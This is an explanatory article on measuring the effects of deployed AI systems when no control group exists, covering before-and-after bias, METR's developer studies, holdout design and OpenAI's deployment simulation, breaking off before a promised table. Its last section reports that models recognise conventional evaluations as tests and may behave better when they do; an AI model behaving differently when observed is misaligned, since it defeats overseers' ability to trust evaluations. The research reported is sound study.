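# Monitoring large-scale AI deployments when there is no control group

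## What a control group does and how AI rollouts lose it

Post-deployment monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means observing a released system and the people it affects to find out what the system does and whether it causes harm. Developers, regulators, outside researchers, and the firms and public bodies that buy AI systems all do it. Much of the work consists of counting things such as wrong answers, complaints and closed tickets. But buyers and regulators often most want to know what effect a system has. For example, a hospital wants to know whether its patients do better because of a diagnostic tool, which it cannot determine from a count of patient outcomes alone.

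Researchers in medicine and economics usually answer causal questions with a control group of comparable people or sites that don't have the system being studied. They use the group's outcomes to estimate what would have happened to the people who have the system if they didn't. Many AI releases leave no such group. An employer gives an assistant to all its staff one morning, or a chatbot company replaces the model behind its product for every user within days. Anyone who monitors the release afterwards has to build a comparison from other material or keep to questions that don't need one.

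### The outcome that nobody observes

Randomised trials rest on the potential outcomes framework, which assigns every person two outcomes over the same period. Y(1) is the outcome with the system and Y(0) is the outcome without it. The effect of the system on that person is

Y(1) − Y(0)

and nobody ever observes both terms. For a person who has the system, Y(0) is the counterfactual: what would have happened to the same person, over the same months, without it.

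The table illustrates the difficulty with an invented case of four support agents. It lists both potential outcomes for each agent, though a real manager could not see both.

| Agent | Tickets a day without an assistant, Y(0) | Tickets a day with it, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| B | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Average | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose that A and B, the two quickest, take up the assistant and that C and D do not bother. The manager sees an average of 20.5 tickets a day among users and 11 among non-users, a gap of 9.5. That gap is a sum:

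gap = average effect on users + (users' average Y(0) − non-users' average Y(0))

9.5 = 1.5 + (19 − 11)

Eight of the 9.5 tickets come from A and B being faster to begin with. Statisticians call this part selection bias, and the manager cannot subtract it because the users' Y(0) is missing.

If the manager instead draws two names from a hat, there are six possible pairs. The gap between the chosen pair and the other two agents ranges from −4.5 to 9.5 tickets depending on the draw, but it averages 2.5, the true average effect. Randomisation guarantees only that the selection term is zero on average, because agents' speed and enthusiasm don't affect who gets the assistant. The term can still be large in a single draw, which is why trials need many participants.

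### What a before-and-after difference contains

Without a control group, it is natural to compare the same people at two dates. Suppose a support desk gives all its staff an AI assistant on the same day. Its resolution rate, the share of tickets in which the customer's problem is solved, is 70% at launch and 74% six months later. The naive conclusion is that the assistant raised the rate by 4 percentage points.

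The 74% is an average Y(1) at the later date and the 70% is an average Y(0) at the earlier one, so the subtraction mixes two changes:

after − before = [Y(1) after − Y(0) after] + [Y(0) after − Y(0) before]

The first bracket is the effect of the assistant. The second is the effect of everything else that changed in six months: new staff, a simpler product, the season, and a looser rule for marking a ticket as solved. The desk observes only the sum, so its two figures are consistent with many different effects of the assistant. If the rate would have reached 73% without the assistant, the assistant added 1 point. If it would have reached 76%, the assistant lowered it by 2 points, and if it would have fallen to 68%, the assistant added 6.

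A change in the mix of tickets could account for the whole gain. Suppose that at launch half the tickets are password resets and half are billing disputes, and the desk solves 90% of the resets and 50% of the disputes. Its overall rate is 70%. If resets grow to 60% of the tickets and the desk gets no better at either kind, the overall rate rises to 74% (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50%).

Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, complain that researchers often report such before-and-after comparisons when a randomised trial is not feasible. They describe a hypothetical organisation whose outcomes were already improving before it deployed a system. Average outcomes are higher after launch than before, but lower than the earlier trend predicted, so the apparent gain is a net loss. They ask authors to report at least the trend before launch and any change in the population's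 makeup. Projecting the pre-launch trend forward is one way to estimate the missing Y(0), but it requires its own assumptions.

Estimating AI's effect from a before-and-after ratio requires modeling assumptions, even when the ratio is very large. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

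### How the comparison disappears

Simultaneous release is the most obvious cause. When everyone receives the system on the same day, no one's Y(0) can be observed from that day on. A firm has to prevent this before launch, for instance by holding back the system from a small share of users, because it cannot recover the control group later.

A group without the product may also be a poor stand-in for a world without AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running studies, nearly all randomised, of how AI assistance changes human performance. One pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, a coding assistant, so any measured effect is relative to the tools the control group has. Another said that a control patient in a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, but a participant in an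 AI study who has an internet connection can open a chatbot in another tab. Paskov and colleagues call this contamination. It makes the two groups more alike, which usually makes the effect look smaller than it is.

Interference occurs when the system affects people who do not use it. Unlike contamination, in which people use a system they should not, it can occur even when everyone follows the rules. Suppose the support desk had given the assistant to half its staff and nothing else changed. Users rise from 70% to 73%. They also get through the easy tickets faster, which leaves the harder ones to their colleagues, who fall from 70% to 68%. The difference between the two halves is 5 points, although users gained only 3 and the desk as a whole gained half a point. Interference can also make the difference too small. If the other half instead picks up good answers from colleagues who have the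 assistant and rises to 72%, the difference is only 1 point, although the desk as a whole gained 2.5.

With interference, a person's outcome depends on everyone's assignment, so Y(1) and Y(0) no longer have one value each. A firm planning a full rollout wants to know the difference between a desk where everyone has the assistant and a desk where no one does. In a half-and-half trial, the firm observes neither, however carefully it randomises. Using separate sites helps if they share no tickets and their staff talk little to each other.

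The treatment can also change during a study. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed, while designing a study, that a nominally unchanged model had begun to refuse more requests. An update like this during a three-month study changes what Y(1) refers to. If it reaches all participants at once, the comparison may still be valid, but it then measures the effect of exposure to a changing product over those months, which can't be attributed to any particular version.

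### When people refuse to work without AI

A control group also needs willing participants. METR had trouble with this in its studies of software developers, and published enough detail to show how a shortage of them damages a study.

The first study ran from February to June 2025. As Davison describes in *Does AI really make coding faster?*, 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI tools for. Most participants chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected a 24% speed-up, and after the experiment they still believed AI had sped them up by 20%. Like anyone else, they could not observe their own Y(0), which here is how long the tasks they did with AI would have taken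 without it.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, more people and almost the same design. Participants described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or disallowed AI for it, and participants recorded the time they spent. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues announced that they considered the data an unreliable signal. The full account from METR (2026) covers 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks, and reports separate estimates for people who had taken part before and for new recruits. In the table, a negative figure means tasks took less time with AI.

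| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new recruits | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second study include zero, so on the raw data alone METR could not rule out that AI made no difference. The change from +19% to −18% is itself a before-and-after comparison, and it compares all 16 original developers with the 10 who agreed to return.

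The larger worry is that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before said they would not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

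This biases the estimate downwards, as an example with made-up numbers shows. A developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four, an average saving of 23%. She withholds three of the four tasks on which AI helps most, because a coin toss might force her to do them unaided. The seven she submits have an average saving of about 11%. Even if METR randomises those seven perfectly and measures their saving correctly, the result will be about half the true figure for her work as a whole, because randomisation balances only the tasks that enter the experiment.

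METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. The direction of the bias seems right, but its size is less certain. METR notes that the selection appears to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some of the reluctance may have been more about money than AI, although METR's interviews and surveys suggest AI was the main reason. Sampling error can also push the estimates in either direction, so the true speed-up could still be lower than estimated.

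Other problems arose after randomisation. Some participants were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks make work without AI look faster than it is, and the study again underestimates the benefit of AI. Some participants did unrelated work while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality in the two conditions, with more tests or fuller documentation in one, so the recorded times were not for equivalent work.

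METR listed six ways forward. Shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, should improve compliance. Randomising by developer, so that each works either always or never with AI, would make developers less likely to withhold tasks, but more of them would refuse to join and the experiment would detect effects less reliably. Setting everyone the same fixed task would prevent them from withholding tasks. The other three proposals don't use a randomised comparison: observational data such as transcripts and code repositories, carefully worded questionnaires, and tests of what AI agents can do on their own.

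The attempts so far show the drawbacks of each substitute for a control group. In an observational study, METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that they completed tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it. The author calls this a soft upper bound and believes the real productivity gain is much lower. One reason is that people use AI for jobs they wouldn't have thought worth doing by hand, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. The estimate counts time saved on these jobs, even though people wouldn't have spent that time without AI.

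METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking separately about speed and about the value of their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the medians for value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own employees gave the lowest value figures of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew that participants in the first study had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR adds that randomised trials may grow more expensive, since doing a task without AI takes more extra effort as the tools improve. If so, control groups will become harder to fund as the effect of AI grows.

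### Comparing a new model with an old one

METR's most recent attempt, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), uses a fixed task. Participants in the pilot had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

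The design avoids both kinds of refusal because participants can't withhold tasks and don't have to work without AI. But the 1.8 is the advantage of one model over another, and the experiment doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

Product tests commonly have the same shape. A company shows the new version to some users and the current version to the rest, and releases the new one if it does better. For the decision about which version to ship, this is the right comparison. It cannot be stretched into an estimate of what the product does to people, even over many releases. With three successive versions, the tests add up as follows:

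[Y(v3) − Y(v2)] + [Y(v2) − Y(v1)] = Y(v3) − Y(v1)

The sum leaves out the first step, from no assistant to version 1. If two flawless randomised tests showed that each upgrade added 1 point to the support desk's resolution rate, but version 1 had lowered the rate by 3 points, the desk would still be 1 point worse off than with no assistant. Paskov and colleagues make the same complaint about AI evaluation in general, that existing methods compare systems with one another and often fall short of measuring how the systems affect users.

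### Which questions need a counterfactual

Some monitoring can do without Y(0) altogether, and it saves a good deal of confusion to settle early which question is on the table.

The support desk can check whether the assistant's behaviour has changed without knowing what customers would have done without it. The desk can give the assistant the same 500 customer messages in March and June and compare the replies. It uses the same messages both times because a different mix of customers would change the replies even if the assistant had stayed the same.

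Judging whether harm exceeds an acceptable rate requires a definition of the harm, a count, a denominator and a limit set beforehand. If the limit is one false promise of a refund per 1,000 replies and a sound sample puts the rate at three, the desk has grounds to act, even if it doesn't know how often human agents used to make the same mistake. This rate does not show that the assistant is worse than the human agents were, since they may have made five such promises per 1,000 replies.

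To tell whether the system changed people's outcomes, we need to know what would have happened without it. Sometimes this is easy to judge, as when the log shows that the assistant made a false promise. It gets harder as the harm becomes more distant from the output. If more customers close their accounts in the six months after launch, the assistant is one possible cause, along with prices and competitors, and the log can't be used to separate their effects.

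METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that the evidence for a change can differ in strength from the evidence for its cause. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It had no version of Anthropic working without AI to use as a comparison, so it compared the company with its own past. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a benchmark index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This measured change is open to dispute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify.

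The cause of the acceleration is much less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. Employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Outsiders can examine the 1.9 figure, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgement for the 80%.

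## Preparing before launch: the question, the baseline and a reserved comparison

A firm that has not launched has more options than METR had at Anthropic, but it loses most of them at launch. Until then, it can measure how its work goes without the system and arrange for some people or sites to go without it for a while.

### Writing down the question

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. Defining it means stating which effect is of interest, on whom, compared with what, and over what period. The question "Does the assistant help the support desk?" specifies none of these. A usable estimand would be the difference between the share of all tickets in the first six months after launch that the desk would solve if every agent had the assistant and the share it would solve if no agent had it.

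Small changes in the wording of the question change what is measured. If the manager writes "tickets on which agents used the assistant" instead of "all tickets", the estimate omits the harder tickets that go to other agents. The question must also define "solved". If a ticket counts as solved only when the customer does not write again within seven days, agents cannot raise the rate by closing tickets early.

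The comparison needs the most care. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to document precisely what business as usual consists of before the system arrives. At a support desk, that means the search tool, the template replies and any chatbot that agents already use through personal accounts. The Center for Global Development's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026) warns that many randomised trials may end up comparing the AI they provide with AI that people have quietly adopted themselves. It asks whether an advisory tool for farmers, built on an existing model, is better than the next general-purpose model to appear during the trial.

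### Choosing what to measure

Usage data from AI systems costs almost nothing to collect, but J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations of social programmes, warns in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) against judging the systems by it. Engagement and technical performance data alone cannot show whether people learn more, earn more or are healthier. The Center for Global Development's *GenAI evaluation playbook brief* gives two examples: students can use a tutoring app heavily without learning, and an unhealthy eater can talk to a chatbot every day without changing their diet.

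Usage measures are still worth collecting because they help explain a result. If the resolution rate doesn't change and only one agent in ten has opened the assistant, the desk has a training problem. If the rate doesn't change even though every agent uses the assistant daily, the problem is more likely to be the assistant.

The UK government suggests identifying the harms worth counting through a "pre-mortem", a meeting in which participants assume that the project has failed and propose reasons. Agents at the desk might predict that they will send drafts without reading them, or that customers who write poor English will get worse answers. The desk can check the second prediction only if it records the customer's language from the start.

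The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader checklist in March 2026. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitoring into six categories. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants in total. The examples in the table are for the invented support desk.

| Category | Question | Example at the support desk |
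|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of drafts that a reviewer judges correct |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times and outages |
| Human factors | Is the output good, and is the system transparent to people? | Share of drafts that agents send unedited |
| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract other customers' data |
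| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Drafts that misstate a customer's legal rights |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Differences in error rates between groups of customers |

Rao and colleagues cover only an AI system and the components that interact with it directly. They leave out societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models, and they define even the sixth category by properties of the system. A firm could therefore fill in every row and still not know whether its customers were better off, so it has to add the outcomes from its own estimand.

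Workshop participants also had trouble with this step. They asked how to define impact, and some said it was often unclear what to monitor. Rao and colleagues add, from the literature on incident reports, that a harm may be spread over thousands of people and be unobservable in any one of them. If the assistant makes each customer 1% more likely to give up on a complaint, no single customer can report that effect, and only a comparison of many customers can reveal it.

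### Measuring the baseline

Participants in the NIST workshops listed setting performance baselines as one of the gaps in current practice. Baselines are hard to set partly because AI often takes over work that nobody measured or makes it possible to do work that wasn't done before. For existing work, the UK government advises changing record-keeping before launch to capture the data the evaluation will need. Evaluators should also check early which figures they can recover from old records, and focus on the outcomes that matter most.

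The baseline needs to cover more than the week before launch, ideally two full years. Suppose the desk solves 71% of tickets from January to June and 69% from July to December every year, because the autumn sales bring difficult disputes. It launches the assistant on 1 January. With six months of baseline, the manager sees a steady 69% followed by 71%, and credits the assistant with a seasonal rise of 2 points. With twelve months, the manager sees a fall from 71% to 69% in July, which could be seasonal or the start of a decline. With two full years, the manager sees the same fall twice and can also compare each month with the same month a year earlier. Few firms will have two years of figures under unchanged definitions, so the desk should also note the date of every change in its products, prices and rules for closing a ticket.

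Some baselines can't be reconstructed after launch. If the desk wants to know whether replies became less accurate, it needs replies from before launch, with enough of each case file for a reviewer to check them. It could save a random sample of 500 human replies, mix them with the assistant's replies later, and have reviewers grade them all without knowing which are which. Grading both sets together also prevents a gradual change in the reviewers' standards from looking like a change in quality.

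### Recording versions and fixing the analysis

For each ticket, the desk should record whether the agent had access to the assistant, whether the agent used it, and which model version and instructions were in place. Access and use need separate columns because the firm decides who gets access, while agents decide when to use the assistant.

The version matters because both the product and the way people use it will change, as Brookings' *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up* points out. Center for Global Development researchers examined 741 AI-related research efforts in a registry of economics trials and found that the average planned length was 11.3 months. At the current pace of releases, that would span more than three generations of flagship models.

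A version history is useful only if someone can match it to the outcomes. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. Their organisations generally tracked versions and settings but did not connect them automatically to monitoring alerts. One financial technology team spent two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in how it took in source data. If the change had been recorded in the same table as the outcomes, the team could have compared its date with the date of the rise.

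The desk should also write its analysis plan before it has any results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out 33 guidelines for randomized trials of AI, with transparency, repeatability and verification as one of its five principles. Choosing outcomes after seeing the results increases the risk of reporting a false positive. If the desk tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level and the assistant affects none of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Naming one main outcome in advance removes most of that risk. The plan can still allow for change. For example, it can state that the analyst will report the periods before and after separately if the supplier replaces the model.

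Alarm thresholds should also be set before launch, because a manager who has already announced a success has a reason to find a limit too strict. The baseline helps to set them. At 2,000 tickets a week and a true rate of 70%, chance alone moves the weekly figure by about 1 point (one standard error). An alarm at 69% would therefore go off in roughly one week in six with nothing wrong. Lowering it to 67% would almost eliminate false alarms but miss many real falls of 2 points. The desk also has to decide what happens after an alarm. Participants told Rao and colleagues that they wanted thresholds that trigger a review or a correction, and one complained that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly.

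### Keeping a comparison without a full trial

The most direct way to preserve a comparison is a holdout, a small share of users or cases from which the firm withholds the system. Teams in two of Leest and colleagues' focus groups do this. If the firm chooses the holdout at random, the difference in outcomes between it and the rest estimates the system's effect for as long as the holdout lasts. The firm forgoes the system's benefits in the holdout and has to maintain two ways of working.

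Interference limits what a holdout of individual agents can measure, because the held-out agents may be left with the harder tickets. Holding out whole sites comes closer to the estimand's comparison, which is a desk without AI.

Staggered release dates are easier for staff to accept because everyone eventually gets the system. With twelve sites and three launches a month, the firm can compare three sites with nine in the first month and nine with three in the third. By the fourth month every site has the system, so the firm has no comparison left for measuring effects that take a year to appear. The firm should randomize the launch order if it can. If the most eager sites go first, the comparison will have the same selection bias as the one between quick and slow agents. A later section covers the complications of analyzing staggered adoption.

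Randomised encouragement suits a product that everyone can already use. The firm leaves access open and gives a random half of its agents a training session or repeated reminders. Suppose 60% of tickets in the encouraged half involve the assistant, against 40% in the other half, and the encouraged half solves 0.4 points more of its tickets. Dividing one difference by the other gives the effect of use:

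0.4 points / (0.60 − 0.40) = 2 points

This figure applies only to use that the encouragement brought about, not to enthusiasts who would have used the assistant anyway or agents who ignore every reminder. It is also valid only if encouragement affects results solely through use of the assistant. If the training session also teaches agents to write clearer replies, the figure will wrongly include the effect of that teaching. Nobody has to work without AI, so the design avoids the refusals that damaged METR's second developer study, but it needs a great deal of data. Because encouragement changes whether agents use the assistant on only a fifth of tickets, the visible difference shrinks to a fifth, and the desk needs 25 times as many tickets as it would in a trial with full compliance.

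The last option is to run the system silently. The assistant drafts a reply to every ticket, nobody at the desk sees the drafts, and reviewers compare them with what the agents sent. This uses computing and reviewers' time and delays the launch, but the firm learns how often the assistant would have been wrong on the firm's own tickets. It doesn't learn whether agents would have caught the errors or whether customers would have been better served, because the drafts affected neither group. The method also works badly for conversations, because the customer's second message responds to the agent's first reply rather than the assistant's draft.

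Leest and colleagues interviewed a financial technology team that combines silent running with a holdout. The team's model scores all cases, but the team does not act on the scores for a portion it calls control traffic. For those cases, the team has both the prediction and the outcome without intervention.

### How large a holdout has to be

The desk wants to detect a change of 2 percentage points from a resolution rate of 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false positive (in a two-sided test, which looks for both improvement and harm) and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true change of that size. If the exposed group is much larger than the holdout, its average has almost no sampling error, and the number of held-out cases is approximately

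n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

n = 7.84 × 0.21 / 0.0004 ≈ 4,100

Here p is the rate without the system, 0.70, and d is the change to detect, 0.02. The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. When the exposed group is not so large, the desk divides the result by the share of tickets exposed. The table shows this calculation for a desk with 2,000 tickets a week. Its last column shows how many tickets would go unsolved because of the holdout if the assistant does add 2 percentage points.

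| Share held out | Held-out tickets needed | Weeks needed | Tickets unsolved because of the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,333 | 43 | 87 |
| 10% | 4,573 | 23 | 91 |
| 20% | 5,145 | 13 | 103 |
| 50% | 8,232 | 8 | 165 |

A small holdout is slightly less burdensome overall but takes much longer. It would run for 43 weeks, close to the average trial length in the Center for Global Development figures, so the desk would probably get an average over several models. For a product that changes every few months, holding out 20% for a quarter is likely to be more useful than holding out 5% for most of a year.

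The number of cases needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. Detecting a change of 1 point takes four times as many cases, about 16,500. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If agents falsely promise a refund in 1 of every 1,000 replies, detecting a rise to 1.2 per 1,000 takes about 196,000 held-out replies. A holdout of ordinary size can't detect that change, so the desk has to rely on a fixed limit and a sound sample of replies.

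The formula also assumes that the desk draws tickets one at a time. Agents would then use the assistant on some tickets and not on others, and might carry phrases and solutions over between them. If the desk holds out whole agents instead, it needs a larger sample, because tickets handled by the same agent tend to have similar outcomes. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tickets per agent and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 400 tickets per agent and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 5, and the desk needs about 20,500 tickets from 51 held-out agents. If agents' rates before launch correlate at 0.5 with their rates afterwards, adjusting for the baseline rate reduces the number of agents needed by a quarter, to about 38.

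### Holdouts for retraining a model

Hospitals have another reason to keep a holdout. Doctors treat patients whom a risk score marks as high-risk, the treatment works, and a new model trained on the records learns that such patients were never in much danger. One remedy is to leave some patients unscored and train the new model on them alone. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how many. Their total cost for N patients, of whom n are held out, is

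cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost per patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost per patient with a score trained on n held-out patients. A larger holdout leaves more patients without a score but gives everyone else a better one. If k₂ falls as n grows, with diminishing returns, and a good enough score beats having none, then a single best size exists.

In an invented example, a hospital system has 100,000 patients and holds out n of them to train a risk score. The event occurs in 5% of the held-out patients, who get no score, and at a rate of 0.03 + 5/n in the rest. Holding out 1,000 patients leads to 3,515 events and holding out 20,000 leads to 3,420. The minimum is 3,195 events, with 5,000 held out. When the rate follows this formula, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population, so a system four times as large needs a holdout only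 twice as large.

k₂(n) is the hard part to estimate in practice because it describes scores that nobody has built yet. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose estimating it mostly from how prediction error falls as the training data grow. They consider it ethically doubtful for a hospital to measure k₂(n) directly by deliberately giving some patients weaker scores.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also proved that, with well-chosen holdouts and update intervals, the excess cost over a perfect score grows no faster than N to the power 2/3, where N is the population size. If the hospital never updates the score, or retrains it on patients whom the score has already affected, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N. Multiplying the population by eight then multiplies the excess cost by about four with holdouts and by at least eight without them. The proof assumes that more data can make the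 model as accurate as one likes. If accuracy stops improving beyond some point, the excess cost grows in proportion to N even with a holdout, though they still expect it to be lower than under the alternatives.

### Objections to holdouts

People in a holdout go without something that may help them. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, take this seriously because they assume that the risk score works. A doctor who ignores a useful score fails her current patient, but if every doctor uses it, the score becomes less accurate for all patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that doing without a holdout is often the unethical choice, since every alternative spreads the inaccuracy over the whole population. The weakness of this argument is that the holdout group goes without the score so that a later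 group can have a better one.

Both teams accept limits on holdouts. Chislett and colleagues doubt that a holdout is justified, even with willing volunteers, when missing an intervention could seriously harm them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest using holdouts for conditions such as tooth decay, which is not life-threatening and which dentists usually catch anyway. Volunteers also seldom resemble the whole population, so a model retrained on them may serve under-represented groups worse. Selecting patients at random avoids this problem but overrides their choice, and selecting whole hospitals makes care depend on where a patient lives.

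For most AI products, the objection is weaker at launch than these medical cases suggest, because nobody yet knows whether the holdout group is missing a benefit. The developers in METR's first study believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The objection grows stronger as evidence of benefit accumulates, which is a good reason to give every holdout an end date.

Practitioners in two of the focus groups, one in industrial technology and one in banking, told Leest and colleagues that regulation and business risk kept them from withholding their systems' interventions. Where a rule forbids withholding, it may still permit a short delay or an encouragement design. Some teams instead ask affected customers whether an intervention was appropriate. This is better than nothing, but customers can't know what would have happened without it. Approval also takes time. One participant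 in the NIST workshops described waiting months to get studies cleared even though they were exempt from human-subjects rules.

**Lost revenue.** Leest and colleagues found that some teams put off online experiments because they were expensive and the effects were small. A firm can estimate the loss before deciding against a holdout. At the support desk, the estimated loss is 87 unsolved tickets out of about 86,000 over 43 weeks, and if the assistant does harm, the holdout saves money. Small effects matter most to firms with many customers, and those firms can detect them by holding out a smaller share of cases. With a million cases, a holdout of about 7% is enough to detect an effect of half a point.

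Doctors may contaminate the comparison by learning how a score behaves and applying the lesson to patients without one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some staff only to held-out patients, where that is ethically acceptable. It is harder to prevent support agents from using chatbots privately. If they use a tool as good as the firm's own on 30% of held-out tickets, a true effect of 2 points will be measured as 1.4, and the desk will need about twice as many held-out tickets to detect it. The desk should ask held-out agents what they use and report their answers with the result.

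An AI model may be replaced before a trial of it ends. Some trials are quick. Center for Global Development researchers cite an eight-week classroom trial in Sierra Leone, with more than 1,700 students, in which an AI learning tool raised maths results by 0.26 standard deviations. For products that keep changing, IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes first measuring the product's impact against not having it, then comparing each new version with the last, using quicker proxy outcomes where necessary. It proposes measuring the full impact again when the product, its users or the world have changed enough. The initial evaluation measures the effect of going from no assistant to version 1, which tests between versions do not measure. Adding later gains to that effect is valid only while the situation without the product stays roughly the same, and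 that situation may change as quickly as the product as free chatbots improve.

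## Predicting a new model's behaviour from earlier traffic

Silent running delays a launch while new tickets come in. A company that already has a model in service can learn much the same from old conversations by having the new model answer them. OpenAI uses this method, which it calls deployment simulation, to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release.

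### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
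4. Add any new kinds to the list and fix a grader for each. A grader is a language model with written instructions for labelling replies, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

If the grader's instructions change, the resulting change in scores can be mistaken for a change in the model. Keeping the grader constant prevents this, though the grader can still be wrong.

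Suppose the support desk replays 50,000 customer messages through a new version of its assistant and finds 40 false promises of a refund. The forecast rate is 80 per 100,000 replies, below the desk's limit of 100. But a count of 40 has a standard error of about 6, so the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 55 to 105 per 100,000. The desk would need a larger sample to rule out a rate above the limit.

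Developers more often test a model on prompts they wrote themselves or chose because earlier models had failed on them. These prompts show how a model handles hard cases but not how often it will go wrong in ordinary use. Models can also recognise many of these tests, and may behave better when they do. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones, 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests.

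### How the forecasts compared with reality

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' products, so the results may not hold for those uses.

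The simulation did best at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved.

That gap is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremist content, where no model failed any challenging prompt, so the test gave no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 directions right and the challenging prompts got 7. The comparison also covers only rates that changed a lot, and nobody knows before a release which ones will. Over all 27 cases, the simulation got 20 directions right and the challenging prompts got 16.

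Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the method would typically forecast a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as either 15 or 6.7. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that may only reflect that some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. A more demanding test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each rate will stay the same as under the previous model.

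For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues made this comparison in 20 categories. The table shows five of them, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

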